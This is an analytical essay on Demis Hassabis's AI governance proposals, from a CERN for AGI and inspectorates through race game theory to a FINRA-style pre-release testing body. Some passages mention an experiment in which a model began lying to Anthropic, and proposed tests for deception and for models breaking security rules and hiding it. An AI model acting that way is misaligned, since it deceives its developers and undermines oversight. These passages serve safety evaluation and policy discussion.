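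Hassabis's later version of the proposal would build AGI. On Google DeepMind's podcast in 2024, he said a CERN for AI was still the best path for the last few years before AGI, according to a listener's notes on the Effective Altruism Forum (*Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*). On stage with Amodei in Paris in February 2025, he said he hoped for a "CERN for AGI", in which countries would collaborate on the last few steps towards the first AGIs (transcribed in Gee, 2026, *Letters #314/315*). This plan is much closer to the single careful project that DeepMind's founders had in mind, so in 2023 he may have been asking only for the part he thought governments might accept.

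The joint laboratory would be a single project, but Hassabis did not want it to lead to a single AGI for everyone. In the podcast notes, he describes countries cooperating to find safe designs, after which different people and countries could have their own AGIs built on them. The plan works only if a safe design stays safe when people change it, and if they have no strong reason to use a different one.

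None of the four institutions proposed in Ho and colleagues' paper would replace the commercial AI labs. The Frontier AI Collaborative comes closest. It would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or develops advanced AI and shares it with countries that couldn't afford their own. Ho and colleagues compare it with Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries, and with the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank. They also suggest, more speculatively, that it could ease a race between states, because a country that fell behind would still have access to good AI.

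Even the more modest laboratory would pose a security risk, because its researchers would need access to the companies' best models. Someone with access might steal the trained parameters, copy a model by collecting its answers, or learn enough to rebuild it. Ho and colleagues reply that many safety tests need only the access that paying customers have. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need its parameters, but they can often use an older, less sensitive model. The laboratory might also draw safety researchers away from the companies building the systems, so Ho and colleagues propose letting them hold posts in both places.

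These remedies help much less with a laboratory that builds AGI, because it would have to work on the newest and most sensitive system. Unlike CERN, it also couldn't publish everything. According to the podcast notes, Hassabis thinks openness is almost always good but makes an exception for technology that can do great harm, including AGI. An AGI laboratory would have a shared budget and international staff like CERN's, but would probably need the security of a weapons programme.

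Others use "CERN for AI" to mean different things. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a European laboratory that would strengthen the EU's economy and make advanced AI more trustworthy. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, slightly prefers the label to "Manhattan Project for AI" but says both could refer to various things. The LessWrong essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a Simon Institute count of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the label.

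The essay's author thinks the versions that politicians might accept would do little for safety. A new public laboratory would be two or three generations behind the companies, so it would add a competitor without slowing anyone down. A research centre would produce safety methods that nobody had to use. The version that would help is a pause in which all the leading companies merge their projects. The author would support this but doesn't expect it, because the chief executives have too much ego.

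This argument assumes that the main obstacle to safe AI is getting developers to follow rules, and that more research won't solve the problem. The argument is weaker if nobody yet knows how to control an AGI, because rules can't require a method that doesn't exist. Hassabis seems to believe that nobody does. According to the podcast notes, he said that ordinary security measures won't contain a system smarter than people and that researchers still have to invent the protocols for it.

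### An inspectorate like the IAEA

The IAEA promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and tries to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments declare how much uranium and plutonium they have and where it is. The agency's inspectors visit to measure it, because missing material may mean that someone is making a bomb.

In Paris, right after mentioning his CERN for AGI, Hassabis said the world needed an inspectorate to monitor both sensible AI projects and riskier ones. An inspectorate makes sense only if there are, or might be, several projects. The IAEA polices many separate programmes, whereas CERN pools the work. A joint laboratory would still need inspectors, because its member governments would want to know that none of the others was secretly running a project of its own.

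Ho and colleagues' equivalent is an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check that they had. The mildest check would be for countries to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could instead examine each country's laws and how well it enforces them, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. The most intrusive option, which the researchers call "partly analogous" to nuclear inspections, would be to find and inspect large data centres.

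The analogy with nuclear inspection is only partial because software is much harder to inspect than uranium. Missing uranium shows up as a shortfall in the store, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place. An inspector also can't tell what a model can do by looking at the file, and has to run tests that may miss something.

The usual reply is to inspect the computers. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips. These chips come from a supply chain concentrated in a few countries, and the buildings that hold them are hard to hide. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitors, perhaps using AI themselves, could examine large training runs closely without revealing a company's or a country's secrets.

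This would work best for the newest models, because training gets cheaper, just as running AI does. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $100,000 six years later, and the inspectors would have to watch thousands of small companies and universities. The inspectorate would have given the world six valuable years to prepare, but it couldn't keep the capability rare. It might also miss AGI that arises from a network of ordinary agents, since assembling the network wouldn't require a giant training run.

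Inspectors would also have to decide what to ignore, since a data centre full of advanced chips may only be used to answer questions from some of the billions of people who already use AI. Ho and colleagues accept that it will be hard to separate tools that everyone should have from systems that need international control, and that a frontier model can be outdated and widely available a year later.

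The LessWrong essay still favors an inspectorate over the other models, as long as a treaty comes first. Governments would agree on a few red lines, meaning things no AI developer may do, and then create a body to verify compliance. The essay's examples include the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, but the IAEA dates from 1957 and the treaty from 1968. This order is mildly encouraging, because it means that countries can set up an inspectorate with limited powers and give it a bigger job later.

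### The United Nations and the Paris summit

In Paris, Hassabis added the United Nations to his list of models for governing AI. Minton Beddoes, who also moderated there, asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb. Hassabis said he worried about such things all the time, and that the people leading AI carried "a huge amount of responsibility—probably too much", as quoted in TIME's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*. He said that something like the UN would ideally govern AI, but that this did not seem very possible given international politics.

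Almost every country belongs to the UN, so rules agreed there would have a good claim to represent everyone affected. A UN for AI could oversee one joint laboratory or set rules for many developers. But the United States and China can each veto any binding decision of the UN Security Council, so an AI body with the same veto rule could not act on a frontier project in either country without that country's consent.

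The summit gave Hassabis good reason for doubt. According to AFP's *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025), 58 countries, including China, France and India, called for closer coordination on governing AI. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative sector", and the United States and Britain refused to sign the text. Those two governments have the most direct power over Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has an American owner. Axios reported that critics had already faulted the text for lacking enforceable commitments.

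Which nations agree to rules matters more than how many do, although Hassabis had said at the summit that rules need most nations to agree. Most countries have no frontier lab, so an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover more of the risk than the 58 signatures did. Ho and colleagues allow that agreement among the states at the frontier might be enough to get started.

Axios reported that Hassabis had no specific plan for getting countries to cooperate, beyond saying that governments, companies, academics and civil society would all have to take part. On stage with Amodei, he was a little more hopeful, saying that cooperation would have a better basis once people understood how much AGI would change. Minton Beddoes suggested that DeepSeek's success might have made it too late for a few leading developers to settle the terms among themselves. Hassabis answered that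 it showed the need for international dialogue. Both could be right, since each new developer that catches up makes an agreement more necessary and harder to reach.

In June, at the SXSW festival in London, he was no more optimistic, saying that international cooperation was the most important thing but looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context". His reason for wanting it had shifted slightly. In Paris he had worried that nations would compete, which assumes that several of them can build advanced AI. In London he stressed that the technology crosses borders and that people will use it everywhere, which would be true even if only one company built AGI.

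He also asked for "smart, adaptable regulation" that could change as the technology did. Treaties are usually slow to write and hard to change. In the podcast notes, Hassabis says that anyone who had regulated AI five years earlier would have regulated something completely different from the generative AI that followed. Ho and colleagues suggest leaving urgent risks to a smaller group of countries and working with expert bodies that can move faster. The LessWrong essay gives a similar example, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed on the treaty and then tightened its controls step by step as experts reviewed the evidence.

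### Why a state might join or refuse

A government might refuse to join an AI agreement because it expects others to cheat or fears that foreign inspectors will pass its secrets to a rival. Ho and colleagues take both worries seriously and note that negotiations over inspection often fail. For example, countries banned biological weapons but never agreed on how to verify the ban.

They suggest several incentives for countries to join. Members could get access to advanced AI or computing power, and could refuse to import AI from countries that hadn't met the standards, much as they keep out flights from countries whose air safety is not certified. Many countries that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force still follow its rules against money laundering because they think doing so is in their interest.

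These incentives would work well on countries that need foreign AI. The United States and China have their own, so they have little to gain from shared access, and their home markets are large enough to survive an import ban. They would need a different reason to join, such as the fear that the other side will build something neither can control. A small group of friendly countries could start without the United States or China, but Ho and colleagues warn that this may make it harder to bring other countries in later.

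Minton Beddoes asked in Paris whether a disaster would have to come first, since the League of Nations had failed and countries created the UN only after the Second World War. Amodei hoped laboratory evidence could persuade people without a disaster. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model to be friendly and care about humanity, then told it the company was secretly evil. The model began lying to Anthropic. Amodei thought persuading people would take evidence about ten times stronger than anything available, and admitted such evidence might not exist, because nobody knew how real the risks were.

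### Who would control a joint laboratory

A single laboratory that built the first AGI would hold a great deal of power, whatever its intentions. OpenAI's founders had feared this about DeepMind, and ownership by a group of governments doesn't remove the problem. The host country could seize the laboratory. The staff would understand the system much better than the officials supervising them. If there were a hard takeoff, whoever controlled the laboratory during those few weeks might be able to ignore everyone else.

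The United States met this objection when it tried to pool nuclear technology. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international Atomic Development Authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it expected the United States and its allies to dominate the authority. Ho and colleagues mention the authority as a possible inspiration for their Collaborative. Dafoe co-wrote a 2019 working paper on the plan's lessons.

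One argument for a joint laboratory is that it would spread power more widely than the likely alternative, in which a single company or government gets AGI alone. Each CERN member state has one vote on its council, and an AI laboratory could copy this. It could also give all members the finished system at the same time, so that no country was ahead. Once the laboratory had found a safe design, Hassabis's plan for many personal and national AGIs would spread power further.

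Votes at CERN are easier to respect than votes at an AGI laboratory would be, because a new particle has no military use. Membership is a harder problem. Ho and colleagues write that a body sharing powerful AI may have to exclude states that are likely to put it to non-peaceful uses, or admit only those that accept common rules. States excluded for this reason would have the strongest motive to build their own AGI, and the race would start again between them and the laboratory.

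## The call for minimum standards at Davos and Stanford in 2026

At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos on 20 January 2026, Hassabis called for countries to agree on minimum safety standards, a more modest proposal than a joint laboratory. He also said he wished AGI would arrive a little more slowly. He raised these ideas twice that day, once on stage with Amodei and once in an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg.

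### A slightly slower pace

The panel with Amodei lasted half an hour, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). Standards came up indirectly, after Minton Beddoes asked whether the public might turn against AI. Hassabis thought it might, then discussed competition between companies and between the United States and China. He said an international understanding would help with "things like minimum safety standards for deployment", and called this "vitally needed".

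He added that a "slightly slower pace" than the labs were predicting might be good, so that society could get the transition right, but that this "would require some coordination". He didn't predict that anyone would slow down, and he didn't offer to slow down Google DeepMind.

Hassabis wanted AGI to come more slowly than "even my timelines", which were already longer than his rivals'. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI and put it five to ten years away. Amodei thought AI might be better than people at everything in one to two years, or perhaps a little longer. "I prefer your timelines," he told Hassabis, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. Both men agreed that slower would be better, but they could have meant very different amounts of slowing. If Amodei's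 forecast was right, slowing to Hassabis's timeline would make AGI take about five times as long to arrive.

Hassabis also wanted time because he was sure that the best minds could solve the technical risks if they had long enough and worked together.

When Amodei asked why the industry couldn't slow down to Hassabis's timeline, Minton Beddoes told him that he could just slow down. Amodei replied that America's adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was very hard to make an enforceable agreement with them. His solution was to stop selling them chips. That would leave a contest between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

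In the summary published with its transcript, Digital Watch says both men advocated limits on chip sales, but in the transcript only Amodei does. It also presents their shared preference for slower progress as a sign that the labs might coordinate, which is more than either man predicted.

Hassabis also mentioned a possible brake on AI that week that needs no agreement. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Albergotti (2026) reports him saying that shortages of parts such as high-bandwidth memory, along with a retreat from open research, were limiting how fast AI could scale up. These limits might act as natural guardrails. A memory shortage slows several labs at once, but it gives them no reason to spend the extra time on safety. It also ends when factories catch up, which may happen before anyone has learned how to control the next model.

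### A pause if everyone joins

Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in a perfect world, where he knew that every other company and every country would pause too. "I think so," he said.

He then returned to his idea of a CERN-like project, which he said might also involve philosophers, economists and social scientists. But he said that a decision by one company, one nation or even the whole West to do that alone "has no use unless the whole world agrees" on at least some minimum standards. He added that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

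By "that", Hassabis may have meant either a pause or the CERN-like project, since he had moved from one to the other. Either way, Chang's question assumed that everyone would stop, while his reply required only that everyone accept some minimum standards, which a country could do while still racing as fast as the standards allowed. A headline saying that he supports a pause would therefore leave out most of his answer. Stellar Moments' long summary of the interview included the CERN idea but not the pause.

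Chang also asked what would happen if AGI arrived in 2030 and the rules weren't ready. Hassabis said he was still optimistic that enough of the leading labs would talk to one another and work together on safety and security, as he said Google DeepMind already did with Anthropic. He called this fallback "peer-based cooperation" and admitted it would come with a lot more pressure. He answered "Potentially" when asked whether Musk and Altman would cooperate with him.

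In January 2026, he expected the stakes and the risks to become clearer to everyone over the next two or three years, so by 2028 or 2029. If AGI came in 2030, the labs would then have one or two years to turn their new agreement about the danger into working rules.

### Why haste pays

At Stanford in May, the university's president, Jonathan Levin, asked Hassabis whether labs competing so fiercely should still regulate themselves. Hassabis said the labs' leaders did discuss safety and security, and that nobody wanted a catastrophe. But he added that making a system safer takes more time and effort than just releasing it. "So a defector has some advantage," he said in the transcript McDowell published, and he called this "the classic problem with the race to the bottom dynamic".

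Two imaginary labs illustrate the problem. Each can be careful and finish its safety tests, or hasty and skip them. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for a lab, combining sales, reputation and safety.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A is hasty** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

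If B is careful, A gets 4 by being hasty and 3 by being careful. If B is hasty, A gets 2 by being hasty and 1 by being careful. A therefore does better by being hasty, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both labs end up with 2, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

Suppose a regulator fines hasty labs more than 1, say 1.5. Against a careful rival, haste is then worth 2.5 and care is worth 3. Against a hasty rival, haste is worth 0.5 and care is worth 1. Each lab does best by being careful, so both get 3. No lab has to pay the fine as long as the threat is credible, which requires someone who can tell whether a lab did its tests.

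This fails if B is outside the regulator's reach. B pays no fine, so it is still better off being hasty, and it gets 4 while A gets 1. A would get 2 with no rule, so it has a good reason to lobby against any rule that doesn't cover B. This is the logic behind Hassabis's demand that the whole world agree.

But he was too sweeping in saying that acting alone is useless. The numbers in the table measure what is good for the labs. For everyone else, one hasty lab may well be less dangerous than two, especially if the main danger is an accident that any hasty lab could cause. The benefit shrinks if the hasty lab uses its advantage to take over the market, because more of the world then depends on the less careful product.

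The labs also face this choice again with every new model. Suppose each lab stays careful as long as the other does, but becomes permanently hasty once the other cheats. A lab that cheats gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. Cheating leaves a lab worse off on average if there is always a better than even chance of another round. The labs could therefore cooperate for a while without a regulator, as long as they can see what their rivals are doing. Cooperation would be most fragile just before AGI, if the labs came to believe that the next model would decide the race and there would be no later round.

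The example also assumes that a lab prefers winning through haste to being careful alongside a careful rival. A lab that feared its own technology enough might not. If haste against a careful rival were worth 2.5 instead of 4, because the hasty lab might ruin itself along with everyone else, each lab would want to be careful whenever it expected the other to be. The labs would then need to trust each other, but they would not need a fine. Hassabis's remark that nobody wants a catastrophe fits this version of the game, while his remark about defectors fits the prisoners' dilemma. He concluded, in line with the dilemma, that someone had to change the situation urgently, with "some form of government involvement".

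### More teams and more information

Two labs are easier to analyse than ten. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman analysed a mathematical model of a race between any number of teams. They wrote the paper at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, long before the present race.

In their model, each team has a random level of capability between zero and a maximum called μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works well. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

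A team's enmity, *e*, is how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds a successful AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose a team cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth *s* times *e* to it. But it might have won anyway, with a chance of one in *n* if there are *n* teams, and those wins have now become more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

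*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*).

If this is more than 1, the teams choose total safety. Otherwise, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity halves the winner's safety level.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability and the case in which everyone's capability is public. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

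| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row. Public information about capabilities also makes it more dangerous, though the reason is less obvious. The second-placed team can see how much safety it would have to give up to overtake the leader, so the leader has to cut its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk. The leader's safety level ends up equal to its lead divided by the enmity, so it takes bigger risks when its lead is smaller.

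As an exception to the rule about numbers, extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 10 and the same enmity, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%. In this case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

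Reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk in all the cases. When no team has any information, halving the enmity between the five teams in the table's first row cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects. Merging reduces the number of teams and also makes former rivals want the same outcome. Hassabis's CERN for AGI would be the extreme case of merging, with only one team left.

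The finding about information complicates Hassabis's call at Stanford for more forums where the labs could discuss risks candidly. Going by the model, talks about safety could build trust and lower enmity, but lab leaders might hurry if they also learned how close their rivals were. Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy can make trust and agreements harder. In 2013 they thought AI researchers were close to the case with no information, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. By 2026 anyone could compare the labs' released AI models on public benchmarks, but not their unreleased ones.

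The model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. With five teams, no information, μ at 2 and enmity at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4. If a rule required 0.8, all five would choose exactly 0.8, and the risk would fall from 60% to 20%. The most capable team would still win, because every team would have given up the same amount of speed. The best case for minimum standards is that they can make the winner more careful without changing who wins. As in the two-lab example, this works only if the rule covers every team.

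These results are proofs about a model that depends heavily on the single-winner view, in which the first AI settles everything and so only the winner's safety counts. If several labs reached AGI within months of one another, each could cause a disaster. If five labs each had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 41%. But coming second would also be less of a loss, so the labs would have less reason to take risks. The model can't show which effect would be larger.

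It also assumes that safety work always slows labs down, but labs don't need a treaty to do the safety work their customers want, such as stopping an AI agent from deleting files.

### Is a conditional promise worth anything?

A lab that supports a conditional slowdown is willing to slow or pause development only if the other companies and countries do the same. Critics think this excuses inaction, because a lab can sound responsible while relying on a condition that may never be met. Defenders say a lab that slows down alone only lets someone less careful take the lead.

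A few months before Davos, Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices with a similar demand, that Hassabis publicly promise to halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi, who later made a documentary about the protest, writes in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race* that it received internal support from employees.

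In the debate about the strike, one sceptic argued that the other companies were very unlikely to agree to such a promise unless the US government told them to, so Trazzi should ask the labs to lobby for a law that stopped everyone. A more sympathetic commenter thought the demand was clever because the lab would lose almost nothing by agreeing, and campaigners for a pause would gain a valuable statement.

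Hassabis's answer to Chang fell short of what Trazzi wanted. Trazzi asked for a commitment on behalf of the lab, but Hassabis said only that he thought he would advocate a pause. The condition was also harder to meet, because Chang's question added every country to the major AI companies covered by Trazzi's. The wording was Chang's, but Hassabis's own remarks about the whole world were just as demanding.

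A pause is much less likely if its condition requires many parties to agree. Suppose ten companies and governments must agree, and each has a 90% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that all ten agree is only 35%, compared with 59% if only five were needed. In practice they would influence one another, so a few early agreements could make the rest more likely, and one important refusal could prevent the pause. A condition that covers "every country" also requires agreement from many countries that have no frontier lab to pause. Someone who really wanted the condition met would start by requiring as few parties as safety allowed.

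Amodei made the defenders' case on stage when he said he couldn't slow down alone. The two-lab example supports him, since a careful lab with a hasty rival gets the worst outcome in the table, but the support is weaker if a lab can slow down a little without losing its place. In the model with public information, a leader can be safer the larger its lead is. Hassabis told the Davos audience that Google was back at the top of the leaderboards, and he estimated that the best Chinese labs were months behind. If he was right, his lab could have been somewhat more careful without waiting for anyone, even if it couldn't have stopped.

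Amodei's later conduct supports this, since Anthropic adopted its 14-day delays without waiting for a worldwide agreement. Labs can choose from many speeds between a full pause and a full race, and the argument against slowing down alone gets weaker the less a lab has to give up.

Amodei's plan to withhold chips is meant to remove a competitor instead of persuading it. In the model, this should increase the leader's lead and so make the leader safer, but it may also raise enmity. If the lead and enmity both doubled, the leader would be exactly as reckless as before. The model doesn't show which would change more. Amodei is also confident that he and Hassabis could work things out between them, but this leaves out OpenAI, xAI and Meta.

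Whether a conditional promise would hold depends on which of the two games the labs are playing. If they would rather be careful together than win by rushing, public promises could be enough, because each lab would want to keep its word once it believed the others. In the prisoners' dilemma, each lab would want to break its promise while the others kept theirs, so a promise to pause would achieve little without inspections and penalties, even if every lab signed it. A promise to pause would also need a trigger, and Hassabis didn't say what a lab would have to observe before it stopped, or who would decide.

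Even so, a conditional promise has some value. By making one, a lab tells rivals and governments that they wouldn't be slowing down alone, and gives the public something to hold it to. Hassabis told Chang that people should judge AI companies by their actions when deciding whom to trust. By that test, the best evidence of sincerity would be work on meeting the condition, such as drafting an agreement, offering to let outsiders inspect the lab, or pressing governments to negotiate. He named no such step at Davos. The critics are right that the condition can become an excuse, but not for a lab that works hard to meet it.

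### How much "minimum" meant

Hassabis used the term "minimum standards" in two ways. On stage at Davos, he meant safety standards that every developer would have to meet. Speaking to Chang, he also meant the least that the world would have to agree on if it couldn't manage a joint project.

A month later, at the AI summit in India, Hassabis told Bloomberg Television that there had to be "some element of international cooperation, or maybe at least minimum standards", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*. He worried that existing institutions might not be strong enough for what was coming. He also said that more autonomous systems would be more useful but would have more potential to do things their designers never intended.

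Hassabis's keynote at the same summit, on 19 February, was vaguer. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026), he called for "good guardrails and monitoring systems" and a scientific approach to finding out what AI systems can do. He praised international summits for bringing governments and technologists together. But he didn't mention minimum standards or a slower pace, and he spent part of the speech on a partnership to bring Gemini to everyone in India.

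His most specific phrase was "for deployment", which he used at Davos. A deployment standard applies when a lab releases a model to customers. Like a delayed release, it could still let the lab use the model to build the next one.

At Stanford, Hassabis said he couldn't be more precise because even the leading scientists "definitely wouldn't agree on a short list" of the checks needed. The science wasn't settled, he said, and progress was outpacing understanding. He again asked for rules that could adapt, this time with advice from the leading labs, because they see new developments first.

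This is a sensible description of the problem, but it is hard to reconcile with a worldwide minimum. If five governments were willing to require two, four, six, eight and ten weeks of testing, a rule that needed all of them to agree would require only two weeks. Letting an expert body set the rules could avoid this, but governments would have to trust it with decisions that might make their own companies lose the lead.

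Relying on the labs for advice has a similar drawback. They know the most about their newest systems, but they benefit from tests that they already pass and that smaller competitors can't afford. An outsider would need enough expertise and access to tell whether a proposed standard protected the public or the companies that suggested it.

Up to the Stanford talk, Hassabis had given "minimum" almost no technical content. He had named no test, passing score, inspector or penalty. He told Levin that he had some ideas and would probably talk about them later in the year. He published them in July, and they included an American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

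## The standards body proposed in July 2026

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which set out the ideas he had promised his Stanford audience. He wanted the United States to create a standards body that would test the most capable AI models before their developers released them. Testing would be voluntary at first, but passing could later become a condition of selling a model in America. He signed the essay as chief executive of Google DeepMind, three weeks before he gave up that post.

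### The restrictions of June 2026

The American government had just begun restricting models without having any such system in place. In May the White House had postponed an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models. Semafor reported that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the investor David Sacks had persuaded it to do so. A lighter order on cybersecurity followed. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, it put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for AI cyber threats and gave Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, a role in designating "covered frontier models".

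Then fear of cyberattacks led officials to act case by case. An export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight in June, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, as Axios reported. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. OpenAI released the model to the public in July, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

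Hassabis called the action against Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call". When officials improvise, a lab can't find out in advance what would satisfy them. Even a company with little interest in safety would therefore want an established procedure, so rival labs' support for his plan is weak evidence that they had become more cautious.

Hassabis probably had the idea before the June restrictions gave him an opportunity to propose it. According to Axios, he had spent months briefing the administration, other lab leaders and European officials before he published. On 17 June he and Altman attended a working lunch on AI with Donald Trump and the other G7 leaders in Evian, France. A Reuters photograph in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* shows them there. Hassabis could have promoted the plan to Trump that day, but the photograph is not evidence that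 he did.

He told Axios that he wanted the body working within months, ideally "before year-end". He was hurrying partly because, he said, open-weight models might within 18 months have the cyber abilities of that summer's models, along with far more serious biological and nuclear ones. If that happened, he said, no government could control the open-weight models. He added that the big labs' own future models would be dangerous too.

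### What FINRA does

Hassabis modelled the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses people who work in securities, watches each day's trading for manipulation and settles disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Its members fund it through fees. People call this self-regulation, although a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA.

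Hassabis wanted AI companies to provide most of the body's funding, because it would need first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He told Axios that the independent members should be a majority, and that he would like them to include winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize.

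FINRA is a better model for the AI body's funding than for its work. FINRA mostly checks whether brokers have followed settled rules, while the AI body would have to look for abilities that nobody has measured before. Three experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations also point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security secret. A test showing exactly how a model could break into a bank would be such a secret. A body with early access to every lab's unreleased models would also be among the world's most attractive targets for spies.

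### From benchmark to release

The following example shows how the process would work for Heron, an imaginary model from an American lab that keeps its models closed. The scores and dates are invented, but the steps are the ones Hassabis proposed.

The body would first decide whether Heron counted as a frontier model, using benchmarks and thresholds that it chose and updated as AI improved. If the threshold were 70 and Heron scored 74, Heron would be "Frontier-class" and its developer would be a "Frontier Lab". Models below the threshold, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The body would encourage a Frontier Lab to publish technical details of its models, keep its computers secure, vet important staff and spend enough on safety research.

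Heron's developer would then share it for review "up to 30 days before release", so Hassabis asked for a review of at most 30 days. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes it as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger rule. Under Hassabis's wording, the developer could hand Heron over on a Friday, release it on the Monday, and still have taken part. Testers might learn something in a weekend, but probably not enough to justify delaying the launch.

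The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers. Government agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with tests involving national security. Testers would also examine how Heron behaves as an agent, looking for deception and attempts to get around its safeguards. For example, they might give it a job in which a security rule blocks the quickest solution, then see whether it breaks the rule and whether it admits doing so. They would also check that it watermarks the images it generates and that people can read the reasoning it writes out as it works.

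At first, the body would develop these tests in consultation with the labs. Hassabis wanted it eventually to write its own "held-out" tests, which the labs would not see in advance, and to replace outdated ones, perhaps every quarter. Held-out tests would stop developers from tuning their models to known questions, as some may already do on public benchmarks. But a test is hard to keep secret if the model runs on its developer's servers, where the developer could record every question. The testers would need their own copy of the model, or a firm guarantee that nobody was recording the questions.

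If they found that Heron gave too much help to someone making a dangerous virus, its developer could fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead anyway during the voluntary stage. Hassabis wrote that a mandatory stage "could quickly follow" once the assessment had proved "effective and robust". Heron would then have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the American market. He gave no date and didn't say who would decide that the assessment was good enough.

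Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary participation, but told Kahn's readers that the proposal lacked "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards. Hassabis had suggested that outside auditors could help with the tests, but not that they should check the labs' overall compliance.

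Even a mandatory review would cover only the release to customers, so it would leave the same gap as the deployment standards that Hassabis mentioned at Davos. If Heron failed its review, its developer could still use it for the next six months to help build its successor.

After release, the lab would work with the body to fix any critical weaknesses found. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs. This goes beyond Hassabis's answer to Chang in January, when he said he thought he would support a pause but named nobody to organise one. But he still didn't say what evidence would trigger a slowdown, who would order it or what would happen to a lab that refused. In September he supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards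 body* (2026).

A federally supervised body could be useful even if every lab wanted to slow down. Competitors who privately agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law, and the body could give them a lawful way to make such an agreement.

### An open-weight model from China

Hassabis wrote that the framework could apply to frontier models from any country, open or closed. Suppose a Chinese lab has built a model called Willow, which also scores 74, and plans to publish its weights.

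Willow's developer might take part for the publicity even while testing is voluntary. Hassabis told Axios that being designated a Frontier Lab would be a "prestige kind of asset". A little-known company might well value an official American statement that its model is powerful and safe, but one that expected to fail would have no reason to apply.

Once testing was mandatory, Willow would be barred from the American market if it failed. The government could probably enforce the ban against American cloud companies selling access to Willow and large businesses using it. But anyone could still download the model from a server abroad and run it privately, including criminals planning cyberattacks, who are unlikely to care whether it is certified. The developer also couldn't withdraw Willow or repair copies already in use, so the step in which labs fix problems after release would hardly work.

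The rule therefore covers open-weight models, but they largely escape enforcement. Once Willow's weights were public, the body could still test the model without the Chinese lab's help, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. It could run its held-out tests on its own computers, so Willow's developer would never see the questions. The results would come too late to prevent publication, but in time to warn hospitals and banks about what attackers could now do.

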